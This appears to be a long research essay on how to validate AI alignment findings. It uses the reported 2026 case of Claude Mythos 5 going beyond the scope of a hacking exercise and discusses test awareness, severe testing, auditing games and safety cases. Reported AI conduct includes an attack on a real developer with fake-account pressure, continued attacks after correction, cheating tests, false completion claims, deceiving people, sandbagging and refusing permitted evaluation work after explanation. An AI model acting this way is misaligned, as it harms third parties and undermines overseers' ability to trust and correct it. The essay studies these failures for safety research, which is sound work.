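In July 2026 UK AISI tested Claude Mythos 5 on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run it submitted malicious code to the software project of a developer who had nothing to do with the exercise, and created fake accounts to press the developer to accept it.

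Mythos 5 referred to the people it targeted as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. In August the institute still didn't know how far the model had believed this, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). If the false belief caused the attack, the incident would be a clear example of a model behaving differently because it thought it was in a test.

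In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in October by replaying the run. On long tasks, software periodically replaces a model's history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, removed misleading words such as "persona", and inserted up to 16 clarifications that the developer was a real person unconnected with the exercise and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator supplied the results of its actions so that nobody could be harmed. Separately, they asked the model about the situation instead of letting it continue.

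With about four of the clarifications in place, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet even with all 16, it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, it did so in only 3 of 25 runs.

Järviniemi and colleagues think the model engaged in motivated reasoning, reaching whatever conclusion let it carry on with the task. When asked whether the developer was real, Mythos 5 often argued from facts that prove nothing. In 90% of its answers it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files in their projects. It also argued that a proper exercise would never send anyone to attack a stranger, so the developer must be part of the exercise. The researchers listed 15 such bad arguments, all favouring the conclusion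 that the developer was simulated. In the runs with all 16 clarifications, the model also became more likely to call the developer simulated as the task went on, although it had found no good evidence of this.

For this model, the belief that the target was simulated looks more like an excuse for the attack than its cause. This weakens the third premise in one respect. If a model still attacks after learning that the target is a real person, a critic can't dismiss its bad behaviour in a simulation just because it said that nothing was real. This also means that correcting a model's beliefs may not make it safe.

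The replay doesn't refute the rest of the premise. It varied what the model knew about its target, which is different from the model suspecting that its own conduct is being assessed. Järviniemi and colleagues noticed that a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, more often reasoned that it might be in an alignment test, and that models which reasoned this way generally didn't attack. The replay was also a simulation, so Mythos 5 could have treated the clarifications as part of it. Mythos 5 answered that a real person would suffer, which is evidence against this, but a model's answers may not reflect what it believes.

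### Better behaved or more suspicious?

The same researchers then built 100 simulated hacking exercises, each with a tempting but forbidden target. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to that target in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Three newer Claude models did so in 1% of runs or fewer. GPT-5.5 never did, but its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, so it may try when the target is easier to attack.

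The improvement among the Claude models could be real, or they could simply be better at spotting the test. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and the newer models did so far more often. Suppose a model suspects a test in a fraction *a* of runs and never attacks in those, and attacks in a fraction *p* of the others. The observed rate is then

observed = (1 − a) × p

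If a model suspects a test in 95% of runs and doesn't attack in those, but attacks in 20% of the others, its measured attack rate will be 1%. A model that never suspects a test and attacks in 1% of all runs will have the same rate. In deployment, where there may be little to arouse suspicion, the first model could attack twenty times as often as the second.

Looking only at the runs without suspicion would help to tell them apart. In 500 runs, the suspicious model would leave 25 such runs, about five of them with attacks. But the model sometimes suspects a test without saying so, and the exercises that arouse no suspicion may also be the least tempting. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether training or test awareness explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues say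 only that they can't confidently credit the improvement to better alignment, and their evidence doesn't support a stronger conclusion.

GPT-6 Astra presents the opposite problem. In 89% of runs, it correctly stated that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate may overstate how often it would attack on a real network, though those attacks still broke the rules of the exercise.

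### Realism against safety

The July test was unusually informative because so much of it was real. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models under permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters off, to learn what an attacker could do with them. As a result, an outside developer became the target. Internet access is no longer standard in the institute's hacking tests, according to Anthropic, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) now says that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves. That rule is right, since the developer never agreed to take part. But it forces researchers to use simulated targets for the most dangerous behaviour, and GPT-6 Astra recognised that those were simulated nearly every time.

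Labelling a test as a simulation is also risky, because a model that relaxes its standards when it reads the label becomes dangerous whenever the label is wrong. Anthropic has disclosed four other incidents in which Claude models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, when a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. Partly because of this risk, Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says its surroundings are simulated.

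One promising compromise, which researchers at OpenAI proposed in 2025, is to take a real conversation, delete the last reply and have a new model write another. No customer sees the new reply, so it can't mislead anyone. The method suits the real disputes in the flattery test well, because the team only needs to study the reply.

Testing a new model on recorded conversations works less well for agents. Once the new model takes an action that the old one didn't, the record no longer contains the result, so researchers have to simulate it. The earlier messages also keep the style of the model that wrote them. Li and colleagues replaced up to nine of the final messages in such conversations and found that the original model still affected how much the conversations seemed like tests. This effect didn't decline steadily as they replaced more messages. They recommend using conversations from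 the same family of models as the one being tested, which a company can usually do with its own assistant.

A bigger obstacle is that real opportunities for sabotage are rare. If they arise in one session in 100,000, a replay of 10,000 sessions will probably contain none. Researchers then have to invent the scenario, and its high stakes reveal that it is a test, as they did in the comparison by Souly and colleagues.

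Some evidence about a model emerges only when people use it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the most worrying behaviour of Claude Mythos Preview appeared after a 24-hour review, once Anthropic's staff had begun to use the model internally. Releasing a model in stages exposes fewer people to such unexpected behaviour, though the earliest users still bear some of the risk.

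For the flattery method, replaying disputes would answer most of the question with little effort. For sabotage or hacking, no test is yet both safe and realistic. A closed simulation can still catch misbehaviour, as one did with Mythos 5, but a result showing no misbehaviour deserves much less weight unless the researchers report how often the model recognised the test, as Li and colleagues recommend.

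### The agent running the experiment

A research agent can usually tell that it is in a sandbox too. This matters less than it does for the model under study, because the sandbox is where the agent does its actual work. If it resubmits near-identical models there in the hope of a lucky score, that is how it behaves in deployment. Its awareness becomes a problem when a company checks its honesty on staged projects and then trusts it with real ones. Souly and colleagues' sabotage scenarios were staged projects with models as research assistants, and the models could distinguish them from real projects.

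An agent may also object to research on this problem. One of the institute's researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to help edit transcripts so that models in a test would report being in deployment. It refused, citing concerns about tricking models and the integrity of evaluations, and agreed only after the researcher explained in writing why the work was important. An early version of Claude Opus 4.5 still refused after reading the same explanation.

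## External validation: tests that a false finding would probably fail

The flattery method might have scored well through luck or stubbornness, or because the model had learned to recognise a benchmark. To find out whether it works, a safety team needs a test that the method would probably fail if one of these explanations were true. The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls this a severe test.

### Passing when failure was likely

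Under Mayo's 1996 definition, quoted in *Notes on Mayo's Notion of Severity*, a test is more severe the less likely a hypothesis would be to pass it if the hypothesis were false. A result that agrees with the hypothesis is therefore not enough on its own. Suppose the team asks the trained model twenty of the questions it was trained on, and the model stands firm on all of them. That agrees with the claim that the method reduces flattery, but a model that had memorised its answers would do just as well.

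Research agents can sometimes spot this weakness in their own work. In one study in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, an agent trained a model on a harmless tone and found no harmful actions beyond what it had trained. In its final review, the agent called this result "close to definitional". A human expert made the related complaint that the training data was small and that the agent had barely justified the data's size and coverage.

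Wendy Parker applied Mayo's idea to computer simulations in 2008. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Parker objected that evaluators often do little more than set a simulation's output beside the observations. They should ask whether the simulation would have been unlikely to give that output if the hypothesis were false. Parker also wanted an account of the "canonical errors", the standard ways a simulation can go wrong, with a way of probing for each. For a finding from a sandboxed agent, the list might be:

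- The code doesn't do what the write-up describes.
- The method was the luckiest of many.
- The agent or the model had already seen the test.
- The gain depends on a quirk of the data or of one model.
- The score rose for some other reason, such as stubbornness.
- The model recognised the test.
- Later training removes the gain.

A test that would probably catch one of these errors can be useless for another. Two thousand new questions would expose a method that had worked only by chance, but the user would have to be right in some of them to expose a method that makes the model keep its answer whatever the user says. The team has to check, for each error, whether any test so far would have revealed it.

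Very broad claims are hard to test severely. Newton's theory of gravity passed nearly every test for two centuries, but Einstein's theory predicts almost the same results in those cases, so the tests couldn't have shown that Newton was wrong. Similarly, no test on ordinary conversations is severe for the claim that a model is aligned, because a model that misbehaves only when a rare opportunity arises would pass too. Mayo recommends testing narrower claims against specific mistakes. The claim that a method makes the assistant less likely to abandon a correct answer is narrow enough to test this way.

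### How much a pass should change a belief

Suppose a team gives a finding a 30% chance of being true, and it then passes a test that true findings pass 90% of the time. If f is the share of false findings that also pass, Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

P(true | pass) = (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × f)

Suppose 30 of 100 findings are true, and 27 of those pass whether the test is easy or severe. If the easy test also passes 60% of the false findings, 42 of them get through, and a finding that passes has only about a 39% chance of being true. If the severe test passes 5% of the false findings, only three or four get through, and the chance rises to about 89%.

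The easy test is still useful for rejecting findings. Few true findings fail it, so a failure lowers the probability that a finding is true from 30% to about 10%. But it takes about seven passes on easy tests to support a finding as much as one pass on the severe test, and that holds only if passing one easy test doesn't make a false finding more likely to pass the next.

The starting probability also matters a great deal. If agents search so widely that only 5% of their findings are true, a finding that passes the severe test still has slightly less than an even chance of being true. A team can estimate the starting probability by following up a random sample of its agents' earlier findings.

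In a 2019 talk abstract from the London School of Economics, Mayo distinguishes claims that are well tested from claims that are probable. For example, it is very probable that an AI assistant will know the capital of France tomorrow, even if nobody has tested it. This distinction is a good reason to report how severe a test was separately from how much anyone believes the result. But a team deciding what to do next also needs to estimate how probable the result is.

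Teams rarely know how many false findings their checks let through, but they can measure this by planting some. Luo and colleagues' AI auditor, for example, judged 74% of projects correctly. Half of the projects were flawed, and the auditor wrongly flagged 30% of the sound ones, so it must have passed about 22% of the flawed ones. If a team thought a project had a 30% chance of being sound, a pass from that auditor would raise the estimate to about 58%.

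### Five tests, moving away from the sandbox

The closest test is a rerun by an outside team. Anthropic has released the software for the ten-fault study, and Wen and colleagues have released theirs, so other groups could rerun either study. A rerun would catch a misquoted score and, if it used new random seeds, a method that works only with certain seeds. It would not catch a fault in the benchmark.

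Data created after the agent has settled on a method is a better test for luck and memorisation. The memorising agent in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* would fail such a test at once. Chen and colleagues' held-out benchmarks are weaker tests of this because they were already public. The jailbreak benchmark dates from 2024, so the small model may have been trained on it, although comparing the small model with the untrained model removes much of that advantage. The held-out privacy questions came from a benchmark that the agents were already optimising for, but they concerned a different regulation.

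Shortcuts that also work on the new data, such as choosing the most common answer to a maths problem, would still get through.

Testing on other model families exposes methods that depend on a quirk of one model, but a method that makes every model stubborn would still pass.

Next, a developer can try the method in its own production training, as Anthropic did with one method on Claude Sonnet 4. This reveals whether other training erases the gains and whether the method depends on the unusually tidy data of a sandbox. Stubbornness and test recognition still go undetected if the developer measures success with the same kind of benchmark.

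A failure in production is also hard to interpret, because engineers may have adapted a sound method badly. If only 40% of true findings passed, along with 5% of false ones, a finding thought 30% likely to be true would become 77% likely after a pass, but would fall only to 21% after a failure.

In the test furthest from the sandbox, the team records a prediction about real use before release. For example, it might predict that the assistant will give in to between 12% and 16% of users' wrong objections, down from 20%, while accepting valid corrections as often as before. Half the users keep the old model, in case users' behaviour changes for some other reason, and the graders don't know which model wrote each reply. A method would probably fail this test if it had succeeded earlier only through luck, by making the assistant resist valid corrections too, or because the assistant recognised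 that it was being tested.

The numbers in the prediction are important because a useless method would pass about half the time if the team predicted only that flattery would fall. Testing even a precise prediction misses harms that nobody thought to measure or that are too rare to appear in the sample.

Rubin (2025) argues that recording predictions in advance may help outsiders judge severity in Mayo's sense, which depends on how often the whole procedure would lead to a mistake, but not in Karl Popper's sense, which centres on the theory being tested. Mayo's sense is the relevant one for the flattery prediction, because a team with millions of conversations could always find some group of users for whom flattery had fallen. Readers need to know that the team didn't go looking for one.

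### Finding flaws that someone planted

A known-answer test checks the investigator instead of the finding. The organisers set a problem whose answer they already know and see whether the investigator gets it right.

In alignment research, such a test is usually an auditing game, in which one team trains a fault into a model and another looks for it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) summarises two games from 2025. In one, three of four human teams discovered that a model had a hidden objective. In the other, auditors who could only send prompts and read the replies couldn't identify the models that were deliberately underperforming.

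Auditing games with human players are slow, and nobody can play the same one twice, so Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. They trained each of 56 copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, to have one of 14 behaviours and not to admit to it. One copy always flattered the user, for instance, and another slightly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions. The agent investigated each copy 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses after every investigation and succeeded if any of them matched the planted behaviour.

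Using only ordinary conversation, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Its best tool raised this to 58.0% by having a helper model write many scraps of text for the copy to continue. Other tools lowered the success rate. One altered the copy's internal activity to make it more honest, but the copy then often reported faults it didn't have, and success fell to 22.3%.

The results also varied by behaviour. The agent tried to identify deference to users who are wrong, the behaviour closest to the flattery example, and succeeded in 17 of 64 runs with conversation alone and in 41 of 64 when it could read transcripts from Petri. But the transcripts slightly lowered its overall success rate across the 14 behaviours, because the agent followed the leads in them instead of exploring.

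This is a useful test of how often an agent misses a fault, but it isn't a severe test of the agent's claim to have found one. Every copy had a planted fault, so the test couldn't measure how often the agent would report a fault in a sound model. Ten guesses also leave room for luck, since an agent that listed flattery every time would be right about every model with that fault. A better version would include untouched models and penalize wrong guesses.

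### Planted and natural flaws

Planted flaws may be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues note that their training was narrow and may have changed only a small, readable part of the model. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) studied 33 models that researchers had trained to have specific traits, such as a false belief or a secret word. Comparing a model's internal activity before and after the training gave clear signs of what the training was about. A natural fault may grow gradually over months of training on many kinds of data, in which case a before-and-after comparison will also show thousands of other changes.

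In other respects planted flaws may be harder to find. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models to hide what they did, whereas an ordinary flattering assistant flatters people openly. The agent still reliably found the planted flattery just by talking to the model.

The agent's success rate depended heavily on how the behaviour was planted. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on copies that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confession. It succeeded 22.2% of the time on copies that had learned the same behaviours from example conversations and had the stronger training. Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which set of copies better represents future models, so neither figure is a good estimate of how often an agent would find a flaw that arose naturally.

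Flaws that arose naturally and were discovered late would make a more realistic test. Anthropic could repeat its 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview with agents and see whether they find the worrying behaviour that staff noticed only later. The agents' training data would have to end before anyone described that behaviour.

### Reproducing studies that the agents can't have read

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* suggests that completed research newer than the agents' training data could also provide known answers. The agents would work on problems that require judgement, and people could still check the results.

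*FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), an early attempt, gave agents questions from machine-learning papers of 2024 and 2025 and withheld the experimental designs and conclusions. One question was how a model's accuracy depends on where the relevant information sits in a long text. The published answer is that accuracy is highest when the information is at the start or the end. The agents ran on 2025 models such as GPT-5, and even the best scored below 50 out of 100 on a measure that rewards recovering the paper's findings and penalises unsupported ones. They went wrong mainly in planning experiments and drawing conclusions, rather than in writing or running code.

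Agents running on newer models have done better. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) tested Station, an environment where six agents choose their own research directions and read one another's papers. Without web access, the agents rediscovered an average of 62.7% of the findings of three conference papers. They could usually locate where a game-playing network represented its plans, but had more trouble showing that changing those representations changed its behaviour. Explaining a model's deception or flattery would require that second step.

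The agents' models may have been trained on some of these papers. But AI Scientist-v2, another research system, recovered only 14% to 21% of the findings with the same models, so memory probably isn't the main reason for Station's success. A more serious limitation is that the score counts only the findings that a report of about 8,000 words recovers, with no penalty for false findings.

Station's agents also studied subliminal learning, in which one language model picks up another's traits from data that seems unrelated to those traits. Some of their findings closely matched papers published after the models' training data ended, so the agents can't have remembered them. However, Du and Chung picked out the findings that looked interesting before comparing them with related work, so the matches don't measure how often the agents were wrong.

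In *BioStudyBench*, Li, Karim and Gensbigler (2026) controlled for guessing much more carefully, though in biomedicine rather than alignment. They first gave GPT-6 Sol only the research questions from 2,131 new papers. The model reported no knowledge of 85% of the findings, but it correctly predicted the direction and statistical significance of 83% of those that weren't null results. Agreement with a published conclusion is therefore an easy test, which an agent would often pass without doing any analysis.

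The researchers removed findings that the model had predicted and studies that were otherwise unsuitable, which left 25 tasks. All came from papers published between July and September 2026, after the training cutoffs of the eight models tested. In each task, the agent had to find the public data and analyse it. It passed if its main estimate fell within the original paper's 95% confidence interval or, for some findings, matched the original result's direction and significance. Every model also attempted every task without data or tools.

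GPT-6 Astra passed 94.7% of the tasks with data and 50.7% without. One pass is weak evidence that the agent analysed anything, because a pass is less than twice as likely with the data as without it. Over the whole set, the agent passed about 24 tasks with data and about 13 without, a difference that guessing can't plausibly explain. Averaged over the eight models, data and tools raised the pass rate by 47 percentage points.

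A safety team could easily copy this control by asking a research agent to state its conclusion before it runs anything. If the agent usually predicts the right result, a correct report doesn't show that it did the experiment properly. Any mistakes in the published studies also carry over into the test. Li, Karim and Gensbigler warn that a faulty analysis can match the published answer and a defensible one can differ from it.

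*Unsatz* (2026) avoids this problem by using simulated worlds, each of which runs on a hidden program that the agents have to work out. Agents running on nine models submitted a program in 35 first investigations, and only 6 of those programs solved the world. The agents then got their own program to use in a related world with the same mechanism and in a control world without it. They solved the related world 6 times and agents starting afresh solved it 4 times, a difference too small to mean much. The control world is still useful, because if the program had helped there too, the benefit would have come from something other than knowledge of the mechanism.

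### What hurricane forecasters have

Every storm is a severe test of Google DeepMind's hurricane model, because the model forecasts the storm's path in advance and observations then show the actual path. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026), Michael Lowry reported that the model had predicted storms' paths better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts through 6 September of the 2026 season. Its advantage was as much as 30% at five days, and it predicted storm strength about as well as the official forecasts. The size of the advantage is uncertain, because part of one season contains few storms and successive forecasts of the same storm tend to have similar errors. Later storms will provide more evidence, whether or not it favors the model.

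Alignment research has no test quite like hurricane forecasting. Forecasters learn within days where the storm went and measure their error as a distance, while people can disagree about whether a model's reply was flattering. Forecasters can also compare a new method with the official forecast, which is a strong baseline, but alignment researchers often compare a method only with the untrained model. Unlike a hurricane, a model may also behave differently because someone is observing it.

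Forecasters can also learn from their mistakes fairly safely, because a bad forecast from one model does limited damage when they can consult other models. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that alignment lacks such a safe feedback loop. If an assessment is too optimistic, a company may release a misaligned model before anyone notices the error.

Predictions about some faults are much easier to test in real use than predictions about others. Users wrongly dispute correct answers every day, which gives a model many chances to flatter them by agreeing, and a single flattering reply seldom does great harm. A company could therefore keep a public record of its predictions about flattery, as forecasters do. It couldn't do the same for sabotage, which should be very rare and might do irreversible damage the first time.

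### How engineers match evidence to consequences

Engineers often have to rely on a simulation before it has a long record of successful predictions, which can be dangerous. In 2003, a piece of foam hit NASA's space shuttle Columbia during launch. Engineers assessed the possible damage with a program called Crater, which they had calibrated on much smaller debris. Crater predicted deep damage to the heat-shield tiles, but the engineers discounted the result because the program usually overestimated damage. The shuttle broke up on re-entry, killing its crew.

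NASA-STD-7009, the standard for models and simulations that NASA issued in 2008, grew out of the response to the accident. Its users assess how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be and how much the decision depends on the simulation. They also grade the simulation's credibility from 0 to 4 on eight factors, including verification, validation and history of use.

V&V 40, a 2018 standard for medical devices from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), combines the consequences of a wrong decision and the simulation's influence on that decision into a single "model risk". Suppose a company uses a simulation to choose which of two heart stents to prototype. The model risk is low, because later tests will probably catch a bad choice. If the simulation replaces those tests, the risk is high, and the company needs far stronger evidence that the simulation is right.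 The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took a similar approach in its 2023 guidance on simulations in medical-device applications. That guidance doesn't cover machine-learning models, so alignment researchers can borrow its principle but not its detailed checks.

The National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) distinguishes analysts, who produce simulation results, from decision makers, who use them, and notes that the same person can be both. A research agent that reads the leaderboard to choose its next experiment fills both roles, and it can look up how any score was produced. An executive deciding whether to release a model may see only a summary, so someone else must check the details first.

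### Three uses of the same finding

As with Parker's adequacy for purpose, the evidence that the flattery method needs depends on what someone wants to do with it. A simple rule is to act on a finding when the probability that it is true exceeds

cost / (cost + benefit)

where the cost is the harm from acting on a false finding, and the benefit is the gain from acting on a true one. The table applies the rule to three uses. The ratios of cost to benefit are invented, and the fourth column assumes a 30% starting belief and a single test that true findings pass 90% of the time.

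| Use | Cost : benefit | Belief needed | False findings the test may pass | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the next experiment | 1 : 20 | 5% | Any number | A score from a separate evaluator and a count of all attempts |
| Changing a training recipe | 1 : 1 | 50% | 39% | A rebuild by another agent, new data that includes valid corrections, and a trial on a copy of the production model |
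| Supporting a decision to deploy | 50 : 1 | 98% | 0.8% | All of the above, known-answer tests of whoever did the checking, and recorded predictions that held up in a limited release |

Thirty percent confidence in a finding is more than enough for choosing the next experiment, which takes half an hour of computing. A company needs only a moderately severe test before changing its training recipe, but the test has to cover side effects as well as flattery, because the new recipe will affect everything the model does.

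The standard for deployment is very hard to meet with one test. To be 95% confident that a test passes no more than 0.8% of false findings, a team would have to plant nearly 400 of them and see every one fail. Even then, the planted findings might be easier to catch than natural ones.

A company can also lower the standard by limiting the harm a mistake would do. It could release the less flattering assistant to 1% of users and keep the old model ready. If that reduced the harm of a mistake from fifty times the benefit to twice the benefit, the company would need to be only 67% confident in the finding, and the test would be good enough even if it passed up to 19% of false findings. A limited release offers much less protection against sabotage.

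## Combining many findings into a judgement that a model is safe

Before a company releases a model, it needs a good method for dealing with flattery, and it also has to believe that the model won't hide its mistakes, help with serious crimes or pursue aims of its own. To decide, someone has to combine hundreds of findings, a growing share of them from research agents, into one judgement. Engineers often present this judgement as a safety case, a structured argument from evidence to the claim that a system is safe enough to use.

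*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving, UK AISI, May 2026) argues that the overall judgement that a model is safe could be badly wrong even if the research agents are honest and most of their findings are correct. The paper considers a plan in which a developer first confirms that its current agents aren't scheming (strategically pursuing a hidden objective). Those agents then help to align and assess the next model. If that model passes, it helps with the one after, and people hand over more of the work each time. One wrong assessment could therefore lead to an unsafe model helping to align and assess its successor.

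Agents might also sabotage the research deliberately, but Bowkis and colleagues set that danger aside to show that the plan can fail without it.

### How honest research could mislead

Alignment is difficult to measure directly, because a company can't safely give a powerful model the chance to do serious harm and wait to see what it does. Researchers study stand-ins instead, such as honesty tests, weaker models with a planted fault, or signals in a model's internal activity. Someone then has to decide how much each result reveals about the model the company wants to release.

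Bowkis and colleagues call this a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task. A task is fuzzy if it has no clear rule for marking the answer. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise, such as judging whether a photograph contains a bus. Others are hard because human judgement is systematically flawed, and asking more reviewers doesn't help if they all share the same bias.

Their example is the ether, the medium that 19th-century physicists thought light waves travelled through. Most physicists accepted it without good evidence. This shows that experts can agree and be wrong, but it doesn't show that alignment researchers are wrong about anything in particular today.

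Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents must do the hard-to-supervise tasks well the first time, because a company that releases an unsafe model by mistake may not get a second chance. Physicists had time to correct their mistake about the ether. They eventually gave up the idea after Michelson and Morley's experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905, and nothing terrible happened in the meantime.

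How convincing this is depends on how much harm the first failure does. Developers have recovered from several failures so far. Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic and co-wrote the weak-to-strong study, reports in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that early versions of Claude Opus 4 deceived people at record rates in tests. He says that Anthropic fixed most of this before release and that later models did much better in automated audits. But people could still read and understand what those models were doing. Bowkis and colleagues expect finding and fixing faults to become less reliable as models surpass people.

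### Why agents' errors may be harder to spot

People make mistakes in research too, so the argument needs a reason to think that agents' mistakes are worse. Bowkis and colleagues give five.

The most important problem is optimisation pressure. Developers train agents partly on human approval, which removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the rest. Suppose an agent's papers contain 100 errors and reviewers can see 80 of them. If training removes those 80, the papers are much better, but reviewers who used to catch four errors in five now catch none, so their approval is no longer evidence about the 20 that remain.

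Agents may also make mistakes that no person would. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the purpose of the test to the model taking it. A reviewer who knew to look could easily fix that. Other leaks are harder to spot, because models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from clues that people don't notice.

Findings can also have correlated errors, because agents that run on the same model can share its blind spots. A larger volume of research makes this worse, because it contains more errors and more hidden connections between them, and reviewers have less time for each paper.

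The solution to aligning a very capable system might depend on an argument people can't follow. The argument could use unfamiliar concepts, or rules of thumb that an agent has learned from more data than anyone could read. Wen and colleagues suggest training agents to keep their work legible, which might postpone this problem.

The evidence for these five reasons is uneven. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own figures on impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and in 29% of samples GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished. Those figures show that models behave badly under pressure, but such failures are fairly easy to catch. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found misplaced numbers by hand that a simple search of the files nearly always missed, which is closer to what the argument predicts. The claim about arguments that people can't follow is a forecast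 that today's alignment papers can't test.

### Ten papers with one assumption

An assessment can also fail even when each paper in it is individually sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next model isn't scheming. All ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, for instance that training selects one of the many characters a model learned from human writing. If that theory is wrong, all ten papers could be wrong.

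Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Start at even odds that the model is scheming. If it isn't, each paper is certain to be favourable. If it is, each paper still has a 50% chance of being favourable. When the papers are independent, ten favourable ones leave this chance of scheming:

(1/2)¹⁰ / (1 + (1/2)¹⁰) = 1/1025 ≈ 0.1%

Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the shared assumption is false, in which case all ten papers come out favourable whatever the model is like. A scheming model then gets ten favourable papers with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.201, and the chance of scheming is

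0.201 / (1 + 0.201) ≈ 17%

Someone who overlooked the assumption would underestimate the danger by a factor of about 170, even if they had read every paper correctly. The table compares some ways of adding to the evidence.

| Evidence, all of it favourable | Remaining chance of scheming |
|---|---|
| Ten independent papers | 0.1% |
| Ten papers with a shared assumption that has a 20% chance of being false | 17% |
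| A thousand such papers | 17% |
| The same ten, after a check lowers the chance of a false assumption to 5% | 5% |
| Two groups of five, each with its own 20% assumption | 5% |

Another 990 papers that rely on the same assumption would add almost no evidence that the model is safe, even though agents could produce them easily. Checking the assumption helps far more, and so does having some of the papers rely on a different assumption, provided that the two don't tend to fail together.

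In real research, the assessor has no list of the assumptions that papers share. These assumptions can come from the agents, from biases that human reviewers have in common, or from the field's methods and concepts. Comparing papers in pairs won't reveal all of them, because a group of papers can be linked even when every pair looks independent. For example, suppose two people each toss a fair coin and a third records whether the coins match. Any two of the three results are independent, but together they determine the third.

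The links can also change suddenly. If a new model learned to manipulate its own training, the argument in every paper that assumed it couldn't would fail at the same time.

A cautious reader could trust agents' papers less. Suppose the reader decides that a scheming model would get a favourable paper 95% of the time instead of 50%. Ten favourable papers would then leave a 37% chance of scheming, even if they were independent. This reader is unlikely to be overconfident but has learned very little from the ten papers. Unreliable research may therefore often lead to wasted effort rather than the false confidence that Bowkis and colleagues emphasise. But the 95% figure is another judgement that nobody can easily check.

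### The case for handing over the work

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), mainly because some alignment research is much easier to evaluate than the rest. In some work, researchers only need to see whether a number went up. In what Carlsmith calls normal science, they ask whether an experiment was sound and whether a hypothesis fits the data and makes new predictions that hold. Conceptual research, which includes philosophy and long-range forecasting, can't be checked in these ways at the time, so people can only think and argue about it.

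Carlsmith counts much of alignment research as normal science. He considers it unusually convenient because researchers can look inside their models and run experiments at the speed of a computer, which neuroscientists can't do with brains. People have a good record of evaluating this kind of work, so Carlsmith expects they can safely hand much of it to agents. The agents could then run huge numbers of experiments on how to evaluate the conceptual part of alignment research.

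Known-answer tests can check the method of evaluation rather than the agent. For instance, physicists who don't know string theory could try to reproduce recent string theory results with the help of an AI system that hasn't seen those results. Researchers could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and see which kinds of AI assistance help those people spot the mistakes.

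Commercial incentives should also help. Developers have a strong financial reason to solve the evaluation problem because companies want AI systems that can design products and study diseases, and those tasks are also hard to evaluate. A LessWrong commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research* thinks the comparison with ordinary AI development has limits. In the commenter's view, developers can ultimately measure progress in capabilities by revenue and try again after a failure, while alignment rests on human judgement that may be faulty.

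Carlsmith concedes much of this. If a safety case is wrong, there may be no second attempt, and writing one is partly conceptual work because it means combining different kinds of evidence into an accurate estimate of risk. Carlsmith therefore agrees with Bowkis and colleagues that the final step is hard to check, but they disagree about how much hard-to-check work must come before it. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that building an agent as good as the best human alignment researchers mostly takes more experiments like the current ones. Bowkis and colleagues reply that even routine experiments involve many small judgements, such as which behaviours to look for and how to read a conversation, and that these affect the large judgements.

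That reply is right about the small judgements, but not all of them matter. Many affect only how a chart looks. The ones that determine whether a test could have detected a fault matter a great deal, and people can check some of those by planting the fault and seeing whether the test detects it.

### Can agents learn more than their trainers know?

Another worry is that agents trained by people who are confused about alignment will repeat that confusion in polished form. In *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do*, Clymer (2025) attributes this worry to the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and John Wentworth and sums it up as "garbage-in, garbage-out".

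Clymer answers that trainers need to recognise good reasoning, such as changing one's mind in response to evidence and identifying the important uncertainties, but don't need to know the right conclusions. Trainers would score agents on questions about which the trainers themselves have no strong opinion. How student-loan policy affects university enrolment is a better question than whether guns should be legal, because a trainer with firm views on guns might reward agents for agreeing.

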